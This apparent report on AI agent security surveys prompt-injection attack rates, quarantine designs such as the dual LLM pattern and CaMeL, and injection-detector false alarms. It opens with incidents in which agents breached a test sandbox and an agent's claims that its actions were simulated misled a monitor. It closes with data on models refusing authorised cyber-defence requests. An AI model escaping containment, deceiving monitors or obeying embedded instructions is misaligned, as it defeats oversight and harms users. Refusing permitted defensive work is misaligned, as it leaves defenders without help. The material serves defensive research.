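Anthropic now runs a classifier that monitors for attempts to leave a test environment. It blocks the command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers have to verify that the sandbox is closed before every evaluation. They should first have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that the exercise can be solved. Anthropic has also expanded the training that rewards a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It left some early exercises of this kind out of Mythos 5's training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now calls the omission a mistake.

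OpenAI has tightened its sandboxes. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it also requires automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning in every evaluation with tools. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, an alert like the one on 27 June might have ended the test if staff had rated it severe enough. AISI is building finer network controls and live monitoring, and will give agents internet access only when a test justifies it.

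Outside scrutiny is incomplete. In September, Anthropic announced an agreement giving METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, and AISI has said it intends to work with METR on a review. Neither review appears to be public yet. In October, METR published a related document, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it was based only on the company's August risk report, not on the incident transcripts.

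Anthropic found that the safety classifiers on its public models would have blocked all three of the July incidents. But the classifiers reacted to the opening instructions, which described an offensive exercise, so they would have blocked a properly contained exercise too. A more selective classifier, which Claude Code uses to check each proposed action, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, possibly because that run looked like an ordinary CTF.

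An agent's reasoning can also mislead the monitor that checks it. Anthropic gave the package transcript to a model that reviews agents' work afterward. This monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's repeated statements that everything was simulated had misled it too. When researchers removed Mythos 5's reasoning and left only the user's messages, the commands and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

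## Designs that keep untrusted text away from decisions and tools

Anthropic's monitor flagged far more of the package incident once researchers removed the agent's reasoning from the monitor's input. Quarantine applies the same idea earlier, by keeping potentially misleading text away from the model that decides or acts. Building an agent this way takes more work, and the agent can usually do less, so whether quarantine is worthwhile depends partly on how often current models follow embedded instructions without it.

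### How well models resist unaided

A success rate for prompt injection means little without a description of the attacker and the number of attempts. CAISI showed this in January 2025 with AgentDojo, a public test in which an agent does office, travel, messaging and banking tasks with simulated tools. The best existing attack hijacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 11% of cases. CAISI and AISI then wrote attacks for that model, and the rate rose to 81%. In a separate comparison of five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80% when the attacker had 25 attempts instead of one.

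Newer models do much better against known attacks. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports the model's results against a fixed collection of attacks and an automated attacker, both supplied by the security company Gray Swan. The collection contains 1,804 attacks from Gray Swan's public competitions, chosen because they worked on several models. The automated attacker, Shade, learns from its failures. It trained on the same 40 coding scenarios that Anthropic used to measure its success, and it had 200 attempts at each.

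| Attacker | Attempts | What the rate counts | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed collection | 1 | Chance of success | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Fixed collection | 15 | Chance of at least one success | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| Shade, earlier version | 200 per scenario | Share of attempts that succeeded | 9.26% | 2.68% |
| Shade, stronger version | 200 per scenario | Share of attempts that succeeded | 56.87% | 90.93% |
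| Shade, stronger version, with injection detectors on | 200 per scenario | Share of attempts that succeeded | 12.80% | 18.21% |

The stronger version of Shade succeeded at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1 and in all 40 against Opus 5. Anthropic considers this stress test harsher than real conditions, since most attackers risk detection with each attempt and don't know the details of their target's system. But a malware author can rent the same model, practise on it in private and release only the version that worked. The practice system doesn't have to match the real one closely, since CAISI's attacks were written for the office tasks but also worked on the other three kinds.

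The Fable 5.1 figures include answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which takes over when Anthropic's classifier for cyber misuse flags a request. In the test with the stronger Shade, this happened to about 64% of requests. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. That doesn't prove Fable 5.1 is immune, because the classifier didn't divide the requests at random, and Shade did succeed against Opus 5 directly. But malware and exploit code are the sort of text that such a classifier looks for, so a security team that pays for the newest model may often get answers from an older one that is easier to hijack.

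Results can also change when a test's set of attacks is expanded. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported a 2.0% attack success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts on an earlier version of Gray Swan's test. The 4.8% in the table comes from a later version with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

Outside tests tend to find higher attack success rates than developers' tests do. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it has since replaced, found that indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time and direct attacks, typed in as if by the user, about 0.05% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, which hides attacks in long office tasks and allows five attempts, reports a 33.3% success rate against the same model. The tests differ in their tasks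 and attackers, and PromptArmor, a security vendor, has an interest in high rates, while OpenAI has an interest in low ones.

For newer models, PromptArmor reports rates of 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% for Claude Fable 5.2. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a rate of 50.0%. So a defender who switches to an open-weight model to avoid refusals may get one that attackers can mislead far more easily.

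A test that finds no successful attacks doesn't guarantee that an agent is safe. Claude Code has an automatic mode in which software, instead of the user, approves the agent's actions. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of this mode, commissioned by Anthropic, in which 72 scenarios run ten times each produced no successful attack. The researcher Johann Rehberger then succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of attempts. His web page gave the agent no harmful instruction. The agent downloaded an archive and refused to run the program inside it, but a script the agent had written then loaded one of the attacker's files.

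Better training makes successful attacks rarer, but it doesn't show that a determined attacker will fail. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which attackers who adapted to eight defences against indirect injection succeeded about half the time. Quarantine is designed on the assumption that some embedded instruction will eventually work, and is meant to ensure that the affected model can't do anything dangerous.

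### Two models and a controller

The best-known design of this kind, which the programmer Simon Willison described in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), splits the agent into three parts. A privileged model receives the user's request and can request tool calls. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The controller between them is ordinary software, so instructions written in the text cannot steer it.

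Suppose an analyst asks such an agent to summarise a suspicious email:

1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email.
2. The controller stores the email as a variable, a named container, and tells the privileged model only the name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of whatever is in that variable.
4. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the reply as another variable.
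5. The privileged model asks the controller to show the analyst the contents of the second variable.

The privileged model never receives the email or the summary. An instruction in the email to delete the analyst's inbox would reach only a model that cannot delete anything.

The summary also has to stay hidden from the privileged model, because the quarantined model, if hijacked, could copy the embedded instruction into the summary. Willison gives the same warning about any system that feeds one model's output into another. This arrangement is common in security operations, where an agent that summarises alerts for a second agent can pass on an attack in its summary.

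Willison allows the controller to pass on the quarantined model's answer directly only if the model has to choose from a fixed list of categories and the controller checks that the reply is exactly one of them. A single word such as "phishing" can't carry an instruction, although the classification can still be wrong.

Willison called the solution "pretty bad". The design is complicated, makes the assistant less helpful, and fails if a single programming mistake lets untrusted text through to the privileged model. It keeps the text away from the tools but not from the analyst, who still reads the quarantined model's summary. That summary could contain persuasive advice from the attacker, such as a request to copy some data into a website.

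### CaMeL: checking where the data goes

A variable's contents can be wrong even if the privileged model never sees them. If an analyst asks an agent to block the address behind a series of failed logins, the quarantined model finds the address in the log, the controller stores it, and the privileged model has the firewall block whatever the variable contains. In LevelBlue's demonstration, text in a log made a model name a payroll computer as the source of an attack. The same trick here would block the payroll computer, even though the privileged model had followed its instructions and never read the hostile text.

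Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* addresses this weakness with CaMeL (CApabilities for MachinE Learning). As Willison explains, CaMeL turns the user's command into a sequence of steps in a Python-like language. Before and after each step, it checks that the data involved goes only where it should.

Willison's example is a request to send Bob the document he asked for in the last meeting. CaMeL might write a program that reads the meeting notes, has a quarantined model extract the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it. Because CaMeL writes the program before anything reads the notes, text in the notes can't add a step that emails the whole folder to a stranger. It could still supply a false address for Bob. To prevent that, the system has to track where the address came from, and a rule could block sending a private document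 to an address found only in notes that other people can edit.

A similar rule would protect the payroll computer. The firewall step would accept an address only from the field where the server recorded the connection, never from a model's reading of text supplied by a visitor. In a design like CaMeL, software could use the field provenance that Pandey and Bhujang recommend to decide whether to block an action.

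Someone has to write these rules for every tool, and real work is full of exceptions. If a rule blocks too much, the analyst will get a stream of questions. A rule about where data goes also cannot establish whether a passage of text is true.

### Six patterns and what each leaves open

CaMeL was designed for general assistants. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that anyone can make an agent that accepts arbitrary tasks reliably safe with current language models. They recommend building agents for particular jobs and restricting them accordingly. Once an agent has read untrusted text, they argue, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful consequences. They describe six designs that follow this principle to different degrees:

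| Pattern | What reads the untrusted text | What reaches the part that acts | What an attacker can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | No model; the agent only picks from a list of prepared actions | Nothing | Nothing, unless the attacker controls the request |
| Plan-then-execute | The agent, after it has fixed its list of tool calls | Contents for the planned calls | Those contents, such as the body of an email |
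| Map-reduce | A separate, restricted model for each document | A limited answer, such as yes or no | The answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual LLM | A quarantined model without tools | A checked answer or a variable's name | The variable's contents |
| Code-then-execute | Quarantined models that a fixed program calls | Values that the program handles | Those values, but not the program's steps |
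| Context minimisation | The agent, but software deletes the request before the agent writes its reply | The query made from the request | The query |

CaMeL belongs to the code-then-execute pattern. Context minimisation mainly guards against a hostile user, so it matters less to a security team whose own analysts type the requests.

The agent mostly becomes more flexible down the first five rows, and the attacker's options change with it. An action selector never sees the results of its actions, so it ignores embedded instructions completely but can't investigate anything. Plan-then-execute lets the agent read the results but restricts it to a fixed list of tools, which is a weaker limit than it sounds. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an agent that may only search for files and move them. An embedded instruction could still get it to search for sensitive files and move them to a public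 folder.

They also considered asking the user to approve each command, but found that the user would have to approve a great many, often without understanding them, and that an attacker could make a harmful command look ordinary. They recommend combining several patterns because no single one covers every threat.

### A coding agent that reads other people's documentation

Of the paper's ten case studies, the closest to security work is a coding assistant that can read online documentation, install software packages and submit changes to a project. Text in the documentation could lead it to write insecure code, install a malicious package or send private data to an outsider.

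Asking the programmer to approve installations doesn't fully solve this. A hijacked agent could skip the installation and write code that depends on the malicious package. When the code failed to run, the programmer might well install the package by hand. Limiting the agent to trusted documentation is safer, but then it can't help with most of the libraries programmers use.

The safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider combines the dual LLM pattern with strict formatting. A quarantined model reads the documentation and turns it into a formal description of the library's API, the functions that other programs can call. The coding agent sees only this description, and each entry in it has to fit a fixed format, with names limited to 30 characters, for example.

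Suppose the coding agent needs a library that converts images, and the library's documentation contains an instruction for AI readers to install an extra package. The quarantined model may be fooled by the instruction, but it has no tools to install anything. It can only fill in fields for function names, their inputs and their return values. The instruction doesn't fit any of those fields, so the coding agent never reads it.

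Useful sentences don't fit either. If the documentation warns that a function overwrites the original image, the warning is lost, along with all the examples. The coding agent has to guess what the function does from a short name, so some of its code will be worse.

The protection is also incomplete. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say only that an embedded instruction is unlikely to survive if the format is strict enough, and 30 characters leaves room for a short phrase. A hijacked quarantined model could also fill in the form falsely, for instance by listing the function that deletes an image as the one that converts it. Even a correctly completed form only describes the library, without any check of the library itself, and the malicious versions of the bioinformatics packages in the Hades attack could have come with accurate documentation.

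### What carries over to malware triage

Some of these designs suit malware triage well. The model that reads the decompiled code doesn't need a shell, an email account or access to the case files, so it can run without them. The model can return one of a few labels, which the controller checks before a second model or an ordinary program opens a ticket. Using a separate model instance for each sample, as in the map-reduce pattern, would prevent text in one file from affecting the verdict on another.

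A pipeline could apply the same pattern within a single file by giving each function to its own reader. A comment at the top of the file would then influence only the reader that received it. This would have contained the two-line message in FRUITSHELL. But malicious behaviour often becomes clear only from how several functions work together. One function may collect passwords, another may compress data and a third may contact a server, and each could belong to a harmless program. Whatever combines the readers' answers has to recognise the malicious behaviour without reading the code.

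The strict form works less well for malware analysis than for programming. A programmer can usually manage with a list of functions, but a malware analyst needs details that the list leaves out, such as odd messages, unexplained addresses and strange code. A form could ask whether a program reads saved passwords or changes the start-up settings, which would cover familiar kinds of malware but miss unfamiliar kinds, for which nobody has yet written a question.

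Files can also cause harm regardless of how a model reads their text. A person or program has to unpack the sample and run the decompiler, and Rehberger's attack worked because the agent's own script loaded a hostile file. Keeping the text away from the privileged model wouldn't prevent this if the controller unpacked samples in the folder where it ran its tools. Unpacking needs its own sandbox without credentials, like the one for running hostile packages.

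### Protecting actions and protecting verdicts

Quarantine can stop embedded text from triggering an action, but the quarantined model can still return a false verdict. The designer can list actions in advance, so software can check each one when it happens and enforce a limit. But software can't check whether a verdict is true without analyzing the sample itself. If the model labels a password-stealing file "harmless", the controller can confirm only that "harmless" is a valid label.

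Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge this in their case study of an assistant that screens job applications. A separate model reads each résumé and fills in a form. Text hidden in a résumé can't affect how the system treats other candidates, but it can lead the model to record that this candidate has many years of experience. They consider the remaining risk fairly small, since an applicant could also rank higher by sending an especially good-looking résumé. They make a similar point about a file that causes a model to misclassify it as an invoice, since the attacker could have supplied a real invoice.

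That reasoning does not hold for malware. A correct analysis would not judge a malicious file harmless, so an attacker who can influence only the verdict on their own file has everything they wanted. Limiting the damage to one document works well when the goal is to protect the other documents, but in triage the attacker's document is the one that matters.

This remaining problem can be large. Pandey and Bhujang found that false claims of authority got a third of malicious log entries past a model restricted to fixed labels.

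The separation between actions and verdicts also disappears if the software acts on the verdict automatically. For example, a program might scan a new package and release it to the company's programmers if the label is "harmless". Text embedded in the package can't add a step to that program, but it can affect which existing step runs. An attacker can therefore trigger the release by getting the package labeled "harmless", which is a valid label.

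Chi's *The dual-LLM pattern in 200 words*, an explanation on the website of the vendor Archestra, describes what a buyer should look for: a planner with tools, a worker without tools that reads all untrusted content, and a strict, structured channel between them. Chi says that with this design "prompt injection cannot reach the tools", which is fair if the channel really is strict. The design does not guarantee that the worker's answers are right, so a security team considering such a product for triage should ask about that separately.

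A team can reduce the risk by treating the labels differently. The pipeline can isolate a file as soon as the reader labels it "malicious", because a mistake wastes some time and an attacker rarely gains from having their own malware blocked. If the label is "harmless", the pipeline can hold the file until a sandbox run confirms the label. This works less well for logs, because an attacker may want the defender to block an innocent machine. The rules about where an address came from are more useful in that case.

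For the résumé assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also suggest having the model cite its evidence, much as Pandey and Bhujang wanted benign verdicts to cite log fields. In malware triage, though, a list of the harmless functions the model found doesn't reveal a harmful one it ignored.

### Investigations that nobody can plan in advance

The patterns that fix a plan before the agent reads anything work best when the user's request already determines the steps. For example, sending today's schedule to a manager always involves reading a calendar and writing an email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that most requests to an email assistant are like this, so a fixed plan barely limits such an assistant.

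An investigation can rarely be planned in full before it starts. For example, an alert might report a login at three in the morning. The agent looks up the source address and finds that it also contacted a file server. There it finds an unfamiliar program, whose name leads it to a second employee's computer. Nobody could have included the file server or the second computer in a plan at the start, because the agent learned of them only from material that an attacker may have written.

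Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the same difficulty in two of their case studies. An assistant that works with files can't always commit to a set of commands in advance, because the choice may depend on earlier results. Keeping query results away from the model can protect an agent that answers questions from a database, but the agent then can't judge whether the results answer the question, and most of an investigator's job is judging whether the evidence is sufficient.

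One compromise is to plan in short stages. After each stage, a quarantined model reads the new evidence and picks the next step from a fixed menu, such as looking up an address, listing the programs on a machine or asking an analyst. The controller fills in the details from fields that the organisation's own systems recorded. Text embedded in the evidence could still influence that choice, so an attacker might waste the agent's time or steer it away from the file server. But if every menu item only reads data inside the organisation, the attacker couldn't use the agent to change or delete anything.

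"Only reads" needs a careful definition because, as Willison points out, an agent can leak private data just by requesting a web address that contains it or by displaying an image from an attacker's server. So a menu that includes looking up a suspicious domain on the internet may give an attacker a way to get information out. A lookup in a local copy of a threat database avoids this, although the copy will be slightly out of date.

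The response to an attack is easier to plan in advance than the investigation. The possible steps, such as locking an account or disconnecting a machine, are few, and a playbook usually lists them. The agent can investigate with many read-only tools, then pass a short list of checked facts, such as the account's name and the machine's number, to a separate process that can act. Google's pairing of agents with fixed playbooks fits this division fairly well.

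Untrusted text is harder to keep away from decisions in penetration testing, because almost every step is an action and almost every choice depends on what the target has just returned. A menu with enough commands for good testing would include some that can do serious damage. Quarantine can keep the client's passwords and earlier reports away from the model that reads the target's replies, but the network still has to limit which systems these agents can attack.

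## Injection detectors that flag ordinary security writing

Quarantine usually requires redesigning the agent. An injection detector is much easier to add because it screens text before the agent reads it, so the agent doesn't have to change. Detectors can help a good deal, as Anthropic's did against the Shade attacker. But defenders read about attacks as a routine part of their work, and many detectors flag text that only describes an attack.

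### How a detector scores text

A detector gives each text a score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the text is to contain prompt injection. Ordinary software then flags any text that scores above a threshold, often 0.5. Suppose a harmless security advisory scores 0.6 and a real embedded instruction scores 0.65. With a threshold of 0.5, the software flags both. Raising the threshold to 0.7 lets both through. So adjusting the threshold helps only if harmless texts mostly score lower than attacks.

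An injection detector learns to score text from examples people have labelled as attacks or harmless. It can use any feature that separates the two groups, and vocabulary is an easy one. Attacks often mention instructions, system prompts, tools and hidden text, while everyday questions about cooking or homework rarely do. Advisories, write-ups and questions about prompt injection use the same words because they have to name what they describe.

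In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) inspected a simple detector that adds up weights for single words and word pairs. Words such as "disregard", "system" and "hidden" counted strongly towards an attack. Of 872 harmless texts on security and related subjects, 22.7% contained words associated with overriding instructions. A question about why a particular override phrase would be risky in a legal research tool scored 0.72, and a request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking scored 0.85.

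*The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) describes the difficulty as telling use from mention, that is, whether a text gives an instruction or only quotes one. It reports a test on 2,386 harmless white papers, CTF write-ups and red-team documents that quote or discuss attacks. A word-based detector flagged 51.9% of them, and still flagged 12.3% at a much stricter threshold. The smaller version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a neural network with 22 million parameters, flagged 21.3%.

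### High scores and many false alarms

PIDS-Bench, which Shire and Kim published in September 2026, measures both kinds of error. The researchers tested three detectors they had trained themselves and four ready-made ones. They began with an ordinary test of 3,918 attacks and harmless texts from the same sources as the training data, then used 1,472 harmless texts chosen to be difficult. Of these, 872 were outside texts from public collections of chatbot conversations and instructions, filtered for subjects such as security and system prompts. The researchers wrote the other 600, the curated texts, to resemble attacks without containing any. Two people independently checked a sample of 200 difficult texts and disagreed only once about whether a text was harmless.

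The usual summary of a detector's performance is its F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are attacks, and recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it reaches 1 only if the detector catches every attack and raises no false alarms.

| Detector | F1 on the ordinary test | Outside texts wrongly flagged | Curated texts wrongly flagged |
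|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3, trained by the researchers | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| DistilBERT, trained by the researchers | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| Word-based model, trained by the researchers | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| ProtectAI | 0.904 | 8.3% | 41.0% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.569 | 23.7% | 9.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 0.539 | 10.2% | 22.3% |

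The best detector had an almost perfect F1 score and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless part of the ordinary test, but it flagged nearly a third of the outside texts. Someone who chose it for its F1 score would not have known about this difference.

The first three detectors have an advantage in the F1 column because they had trained on similar data. Among the ready-made detectors, ProtectAI did fairly well on the outside texts but missed about 14% of the attacks in the ordinary test. Llama Guard and Prompt Guard 2 missed more than half.

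Shire and Kim then looked for a threshold that would give the three detectors they had trained an F1 score of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on the outside texts. They trained each type of detector five times, but no threshold met both targets for any type. With F1 at 0.95 or above, the lowest average false-positive rate was 22.6%, for DeBERTa-v3. The lowest averages for the other two types were 24.1% and 27.7%.

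In one training run, DeBERTa-v3 gave 32.1% of the difficult harmless texts a score of 0.9 or higher, wrongly rating them as very likely attacks. A threshold high enough to let most of these texts through would also let through many attacks. Rescaling the scores wouldn't help, because these texts would still rank among the attacks.

All the PIDS-Bench texts are single messages in English, and many were typed by people to a chatbot, so the results apply most directly to analysts' questions. *The Mirror Design Pattern* reports figures for text closer to what a security agent retrieves, but for only two detectors.

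### Why extra training did not carry over

Training detectors on more harmless security writing nearly eliminated false positives on the curated texts but helped much less on the outside texts. Shire and Kim retrained DeBERTa-v3 and DistilBERT with 419 added harmless examples, written in much the same way as the curated texts. DeBERTa-v3's false-positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the curated texts but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the outside texts. DistilBERT's rate fell from 48.4% to 1.2% on the curated texts and from 46.1% to 39.0% on the outside texts. Using 100, 200 or 300 examples made no clear difference, so the number of examples doesn't seem to be the problem.

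The most likely explanation is that the detectors learned to recognise this kind of curated example as harmless without learning to distinguish mentioning an attack from using one. People who write examples to a common set of guidelines tend to produce similar texts, while the public collections contain much more varied writing. Phrasing also matters, as DeBERTa-v3 flagged 59.1% of the outside texts that gave a model a role or told it to run something, compared with 24.7% of the rest. The collection a text came from had a smaller, separate effect.

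Shire and Kim can't confirm that their neural detectors rely on particular words, because only the simple model's weights are easy to read. They also didn't train the detectors on examples that match the outside texts. A security team could try training a detector on its own old advisories and tickets, but no result in PIDS-Bench shows whether this would work.

### NotInject, an older test

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test called NotInject from 339 harmless sentences. They identified words that are much more common in attacks than in ordinary requests, such as "ignore", and used a language model and three people to filter out irrelevant ones. A language model then wrote sentences containing one, two or three of these words. The four open detectors they tested classified fewer than 60% of the sentences correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. In one example, someone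 asked whether they could ignore a warning in their code, and the detector gave almost all its weight to the word "ignore" and reported an attack.

Newer guard models do far better on NotInject. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested eight in *Safety Reconstructed*. Seven flagged at most 3.5% of the sentences, even when these contained three trigger words, and the eighth, Granite Guardian, flagged 10.6%. But these models detect harmful content such as violence or hate speech, and a sentence about ignoring a warning contains none, so their low rates don't show that injection detectors no longer have this problem.

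Li and Liu also trained a detector, InjecGuard, to rely less on trigger words, and it did much better on NotInject than earlier open detectors. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) found that InjecGuard gives the same scores as a detector now called PIGuard, and tested PIGuard on the results that tools return to an agent. Liu (2026) replayed the correct tool calls from AgentDojo and τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, with no attacks present, so every flag was a false alarm. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the AgentDojo results, and it gave the highest possible score to a message that only confirmed a password change.

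False-positive rates for the 15 detectors in Liu's study ranged from zero to over 90%. Several newer detectors flagged almost no harmless text, and one of them, Horizon-Labs, also caught 82.2% of the AgentDojo attacks with the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate. Detectors have improved for ordinary office work, but they can still wrongly flag security writing. The small version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged no harmless results in either of Liu's agent tests, but it flagged 21.3% of the write-ups and white papers.

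### Models trained to resist injection

Developers can also train the agent's own model to resist embedded instructions, but the model may then refuse harmless security text. One such method, SecAlign, uses pairs of answers, one that obeys an embedded instruction and one that doesn't, and trains the model to prefer the second.

In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested two small open-weight models, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B, after SecAlign training. They used 30 general technical texts that contained trigger words and 31 that also concerned security. The trained models refused 3.3% and 6.7% of the general texts, but 45.2% and 64.5% of the security texts. For example, they would accept instructions to override a timeout but refuse guidance on bypassing certificate checks in a development environment. Without the training, neither model refused any of the texts.

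These percentages are rough because they come from one and two refusals among the general texts and 14 and 20 among the security texts, and because the researchers chose the texts to expose failures. Still, the gap is too wide to be explained by a few unlucky examples. But both models are old, and Meta's own version of SecAlign did much better, refusing fewer than 1% of harmless prompts in the basic setup.

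The training also interfered with ordinary work. In 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks, the SecAlign models refused the first step nearly half the time, before reading any outside text. The surrounding software treated each refusal as a temporary error and retried, usually with the same result. Mistral finished one task, down from 49 before the training. Meta's version finished about 86%, so the method doesn't have to cause this damage.

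### False alarms in a day's work

When attacks are rare, even a detector with a low false-positive rate can raise mostly false alarms. In a hypothetical example, a security team's agents read 20,000 documents a day, 20 of which contain an embedded instruction, and a detector catches 95% of those 20.

| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
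| 22.6% | 19 | about 4,500 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 19 | about 200 | 9% |

At two minutes per alarm, an analyst would need about 150 hours to check a day's alarms at the higher rate and a little over seven at the lower one. Shire and Kim similarly calculate that only 7.0% of DeBERTa-v3's alarms would be true, given the same proportion of attacks and the model's low false-positive rate on the ordinary test.

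The 22.6% comes from a stress test made up entirely of difficult texts, so it doesn't predict the rate for ordinary traffic. If 2,000 of the 20,000 documents resembled the outside texts and the detector flagged 1% of the others, there would be about 630 false alarms. A team that mostly reads advisories and malware reports might see a rate closer to the stress test's. To find out, it would have to measure, for example by running a detector over a few months of its own archived documents, after checking that they are harmless, and counting the flags before letting the detector block anything.

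### Mildly worded instructions that detectors miss

Detectors that rely on alarming vocabulary also miss some injections, because an embedded instruction can be as mild as a request to praise the author's cat or a forged approval in a log.

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three released detectors on 150 injection attacks that asked for nothing harmful. Each attack placed instructions in an email or table telling the model to change its answer in some way, for example by translating it. At thresholds that flagged only 1% of harmless prompts in a standard test, ProtectAI and the larger Prompt Guard 2 each missed 69% of the attacks, and the smaller Prompt Guard 2 missed 97%.

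The detectors also classified the missed attacks as benign with high confidence, giving them average scores close to zero. Any missed attack had to score low because the thresholds were low, but most scored well below them. About two in five of the embedded instructions in the study worked on two small open-weight models, and those the detectors missed worked about as often as those they caught.

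At the same threshold, ProtectAI flagged 40% of the harmless documents. When Biswas raised the threshold until it flagged only 1% of them, it missed 99% of the mildly worded attacks, and no threshold could correct both errors.

A much smaller test in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) had a similar result. One detector scored a perfect F1 on the researchers' own artificial test, then caught none of 30 embedded instructions written in the same tone as the business documents around them. A system that combined the detector with several simpler checks caught 22 of the 30 and wrongly flagged two of 20 harmless documents.

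Assuming that a detector catches 95% of attacks is therefore optimistic. ProtectAI and the larger Prompt Guard 2 each caught only 31% of Biswas's mildly worded attacks. At that rate, a detector would catch about six of the day's 20 hostile documents instead of 19, and the other 14 would reach the agent scored as safe.

### What to do with flagged text

The cost of a false alarm depends on what happens after the detector raises it:

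| Response | If the text was harmless | If the text was hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Block it | The agent loses the text or stops the task | The instruction never reaches the agent |
| Label it as suspicious | The agent can still use it, perhaps too cautiously | The agent may still obey it |
| Send it to a quarantined model | The work is slower and some detail may be lost | It can distort an answer but can't call tools |
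| Send it to a person | Someone spends time on it | The person may catch it |

Blocking gives the strongest protection when the detector is right, but false alarms add up over a long task. In Liu's test, one false alarm was enough to stop a task, so one version of ProtectAI that flagged 30.1% of the harmless AgentDojo results would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. If an investigation involved 30 texts, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 26% of harmless investigations would stop (1 − 0.99³⁰).

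The text a detector blocks may also be evidence. An attacker who knew that a pipeline dropped flagged log entries could hide a break-in from the agent by getting suspicious wording into the entries that record it, much as the Hades comment was meant to end an analysis by provoking a refusal. Blocked text therefore needs the same "not analysed" status as a refused file.

Labelling avoids these losses because the agent still receives the advisory or log entry, with a warning that it may contain instructions and is only material to study. A false alarm then does very little harm. But the protection depends on the model following the label, and the evidence on that is mixed. *ResumeShield* (2026) tested a résumé-screening system with 72 hostile documents. Attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time when the system filtered out suspicious text without marking the rest as data, and none succeeded when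 it marked all the text as data without filtering. However, these were fixed attacks on a single task. Similar marking only partly protected Pandey and Bhujang's log classifier, and it didn't protect the CAI testing agent.

A system can also label all outside text, whether or not a detector has flagged it. Meta's version of SecAlign has a separate message type for untrusted data. When Li and Zhao used it for every tool result, the model finished 89.7% of the AgentDojo tasks, so the label didn't interfere with the work. The model also never warned about the attack-like phrases that appeared in about a quarter of the tasks. The software can label a string by its source, such as a malware sample or a web request, without judging its content. For most security work, Li and Zhao therefore seem mistaken when they object that the labelling is circular because the system must first identify which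 text is hostile.

If a system quarantines only flagged text, by sending it to a model without tools, the mildly worded instructions that detectors miss will still reach the model with tools. It is safer to quarantine everything an outsider could have written and use the detector's score as extra information. A false alarm then changes little, and a missed attack reaches only a model that can't act. Even then, a low score shouldn't count as evidence that a file is harmless.

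Human review suits the few cases in which a mistake would be serious, such as when a flagged document is about to influence a change to a live system. Reviewers should see the original passage as well as the agent's summary. Biswas argues that saving time by sending people only the texts the detector is unsure about would leave out the most dangerous misses, because the detectors give them such low scores that they don't look uncertain. Reviewing a small random sample of unflagged documents would give the team a chance to discover what its detector misses.

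## Refusals measured in a cyber defence competition

A false alarm from an injection detector rejects something a defender wants an agent to read. A model can also refuse the defender's own request. Earlier cybersecurity tests of such refusals mostly used invented requests, but *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) used real ones from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers.

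The researchers, from the AI company Scale AI, analysed 2,390 exchanges, each a single request and answer. Of the three models that answered, all from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. They counted every refusal as a mistake, because every request came from an authorised event.

Software labelled the data by searching for words and phrases. It counted answers as refusals if they contained an expression such as "I can't help" or a reference to the model's guidelines. It marked requests as using attack vocabulary if they contained any of 11 words, such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell". Another 11 expressions, such as "blue team" (the defending side) and "authorized", counted as signs of authorisation.

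| Requests | Approximate number | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2,390 | 12.2% |
| With attack vocabulary | 120 | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 2,270 | 11.2% |
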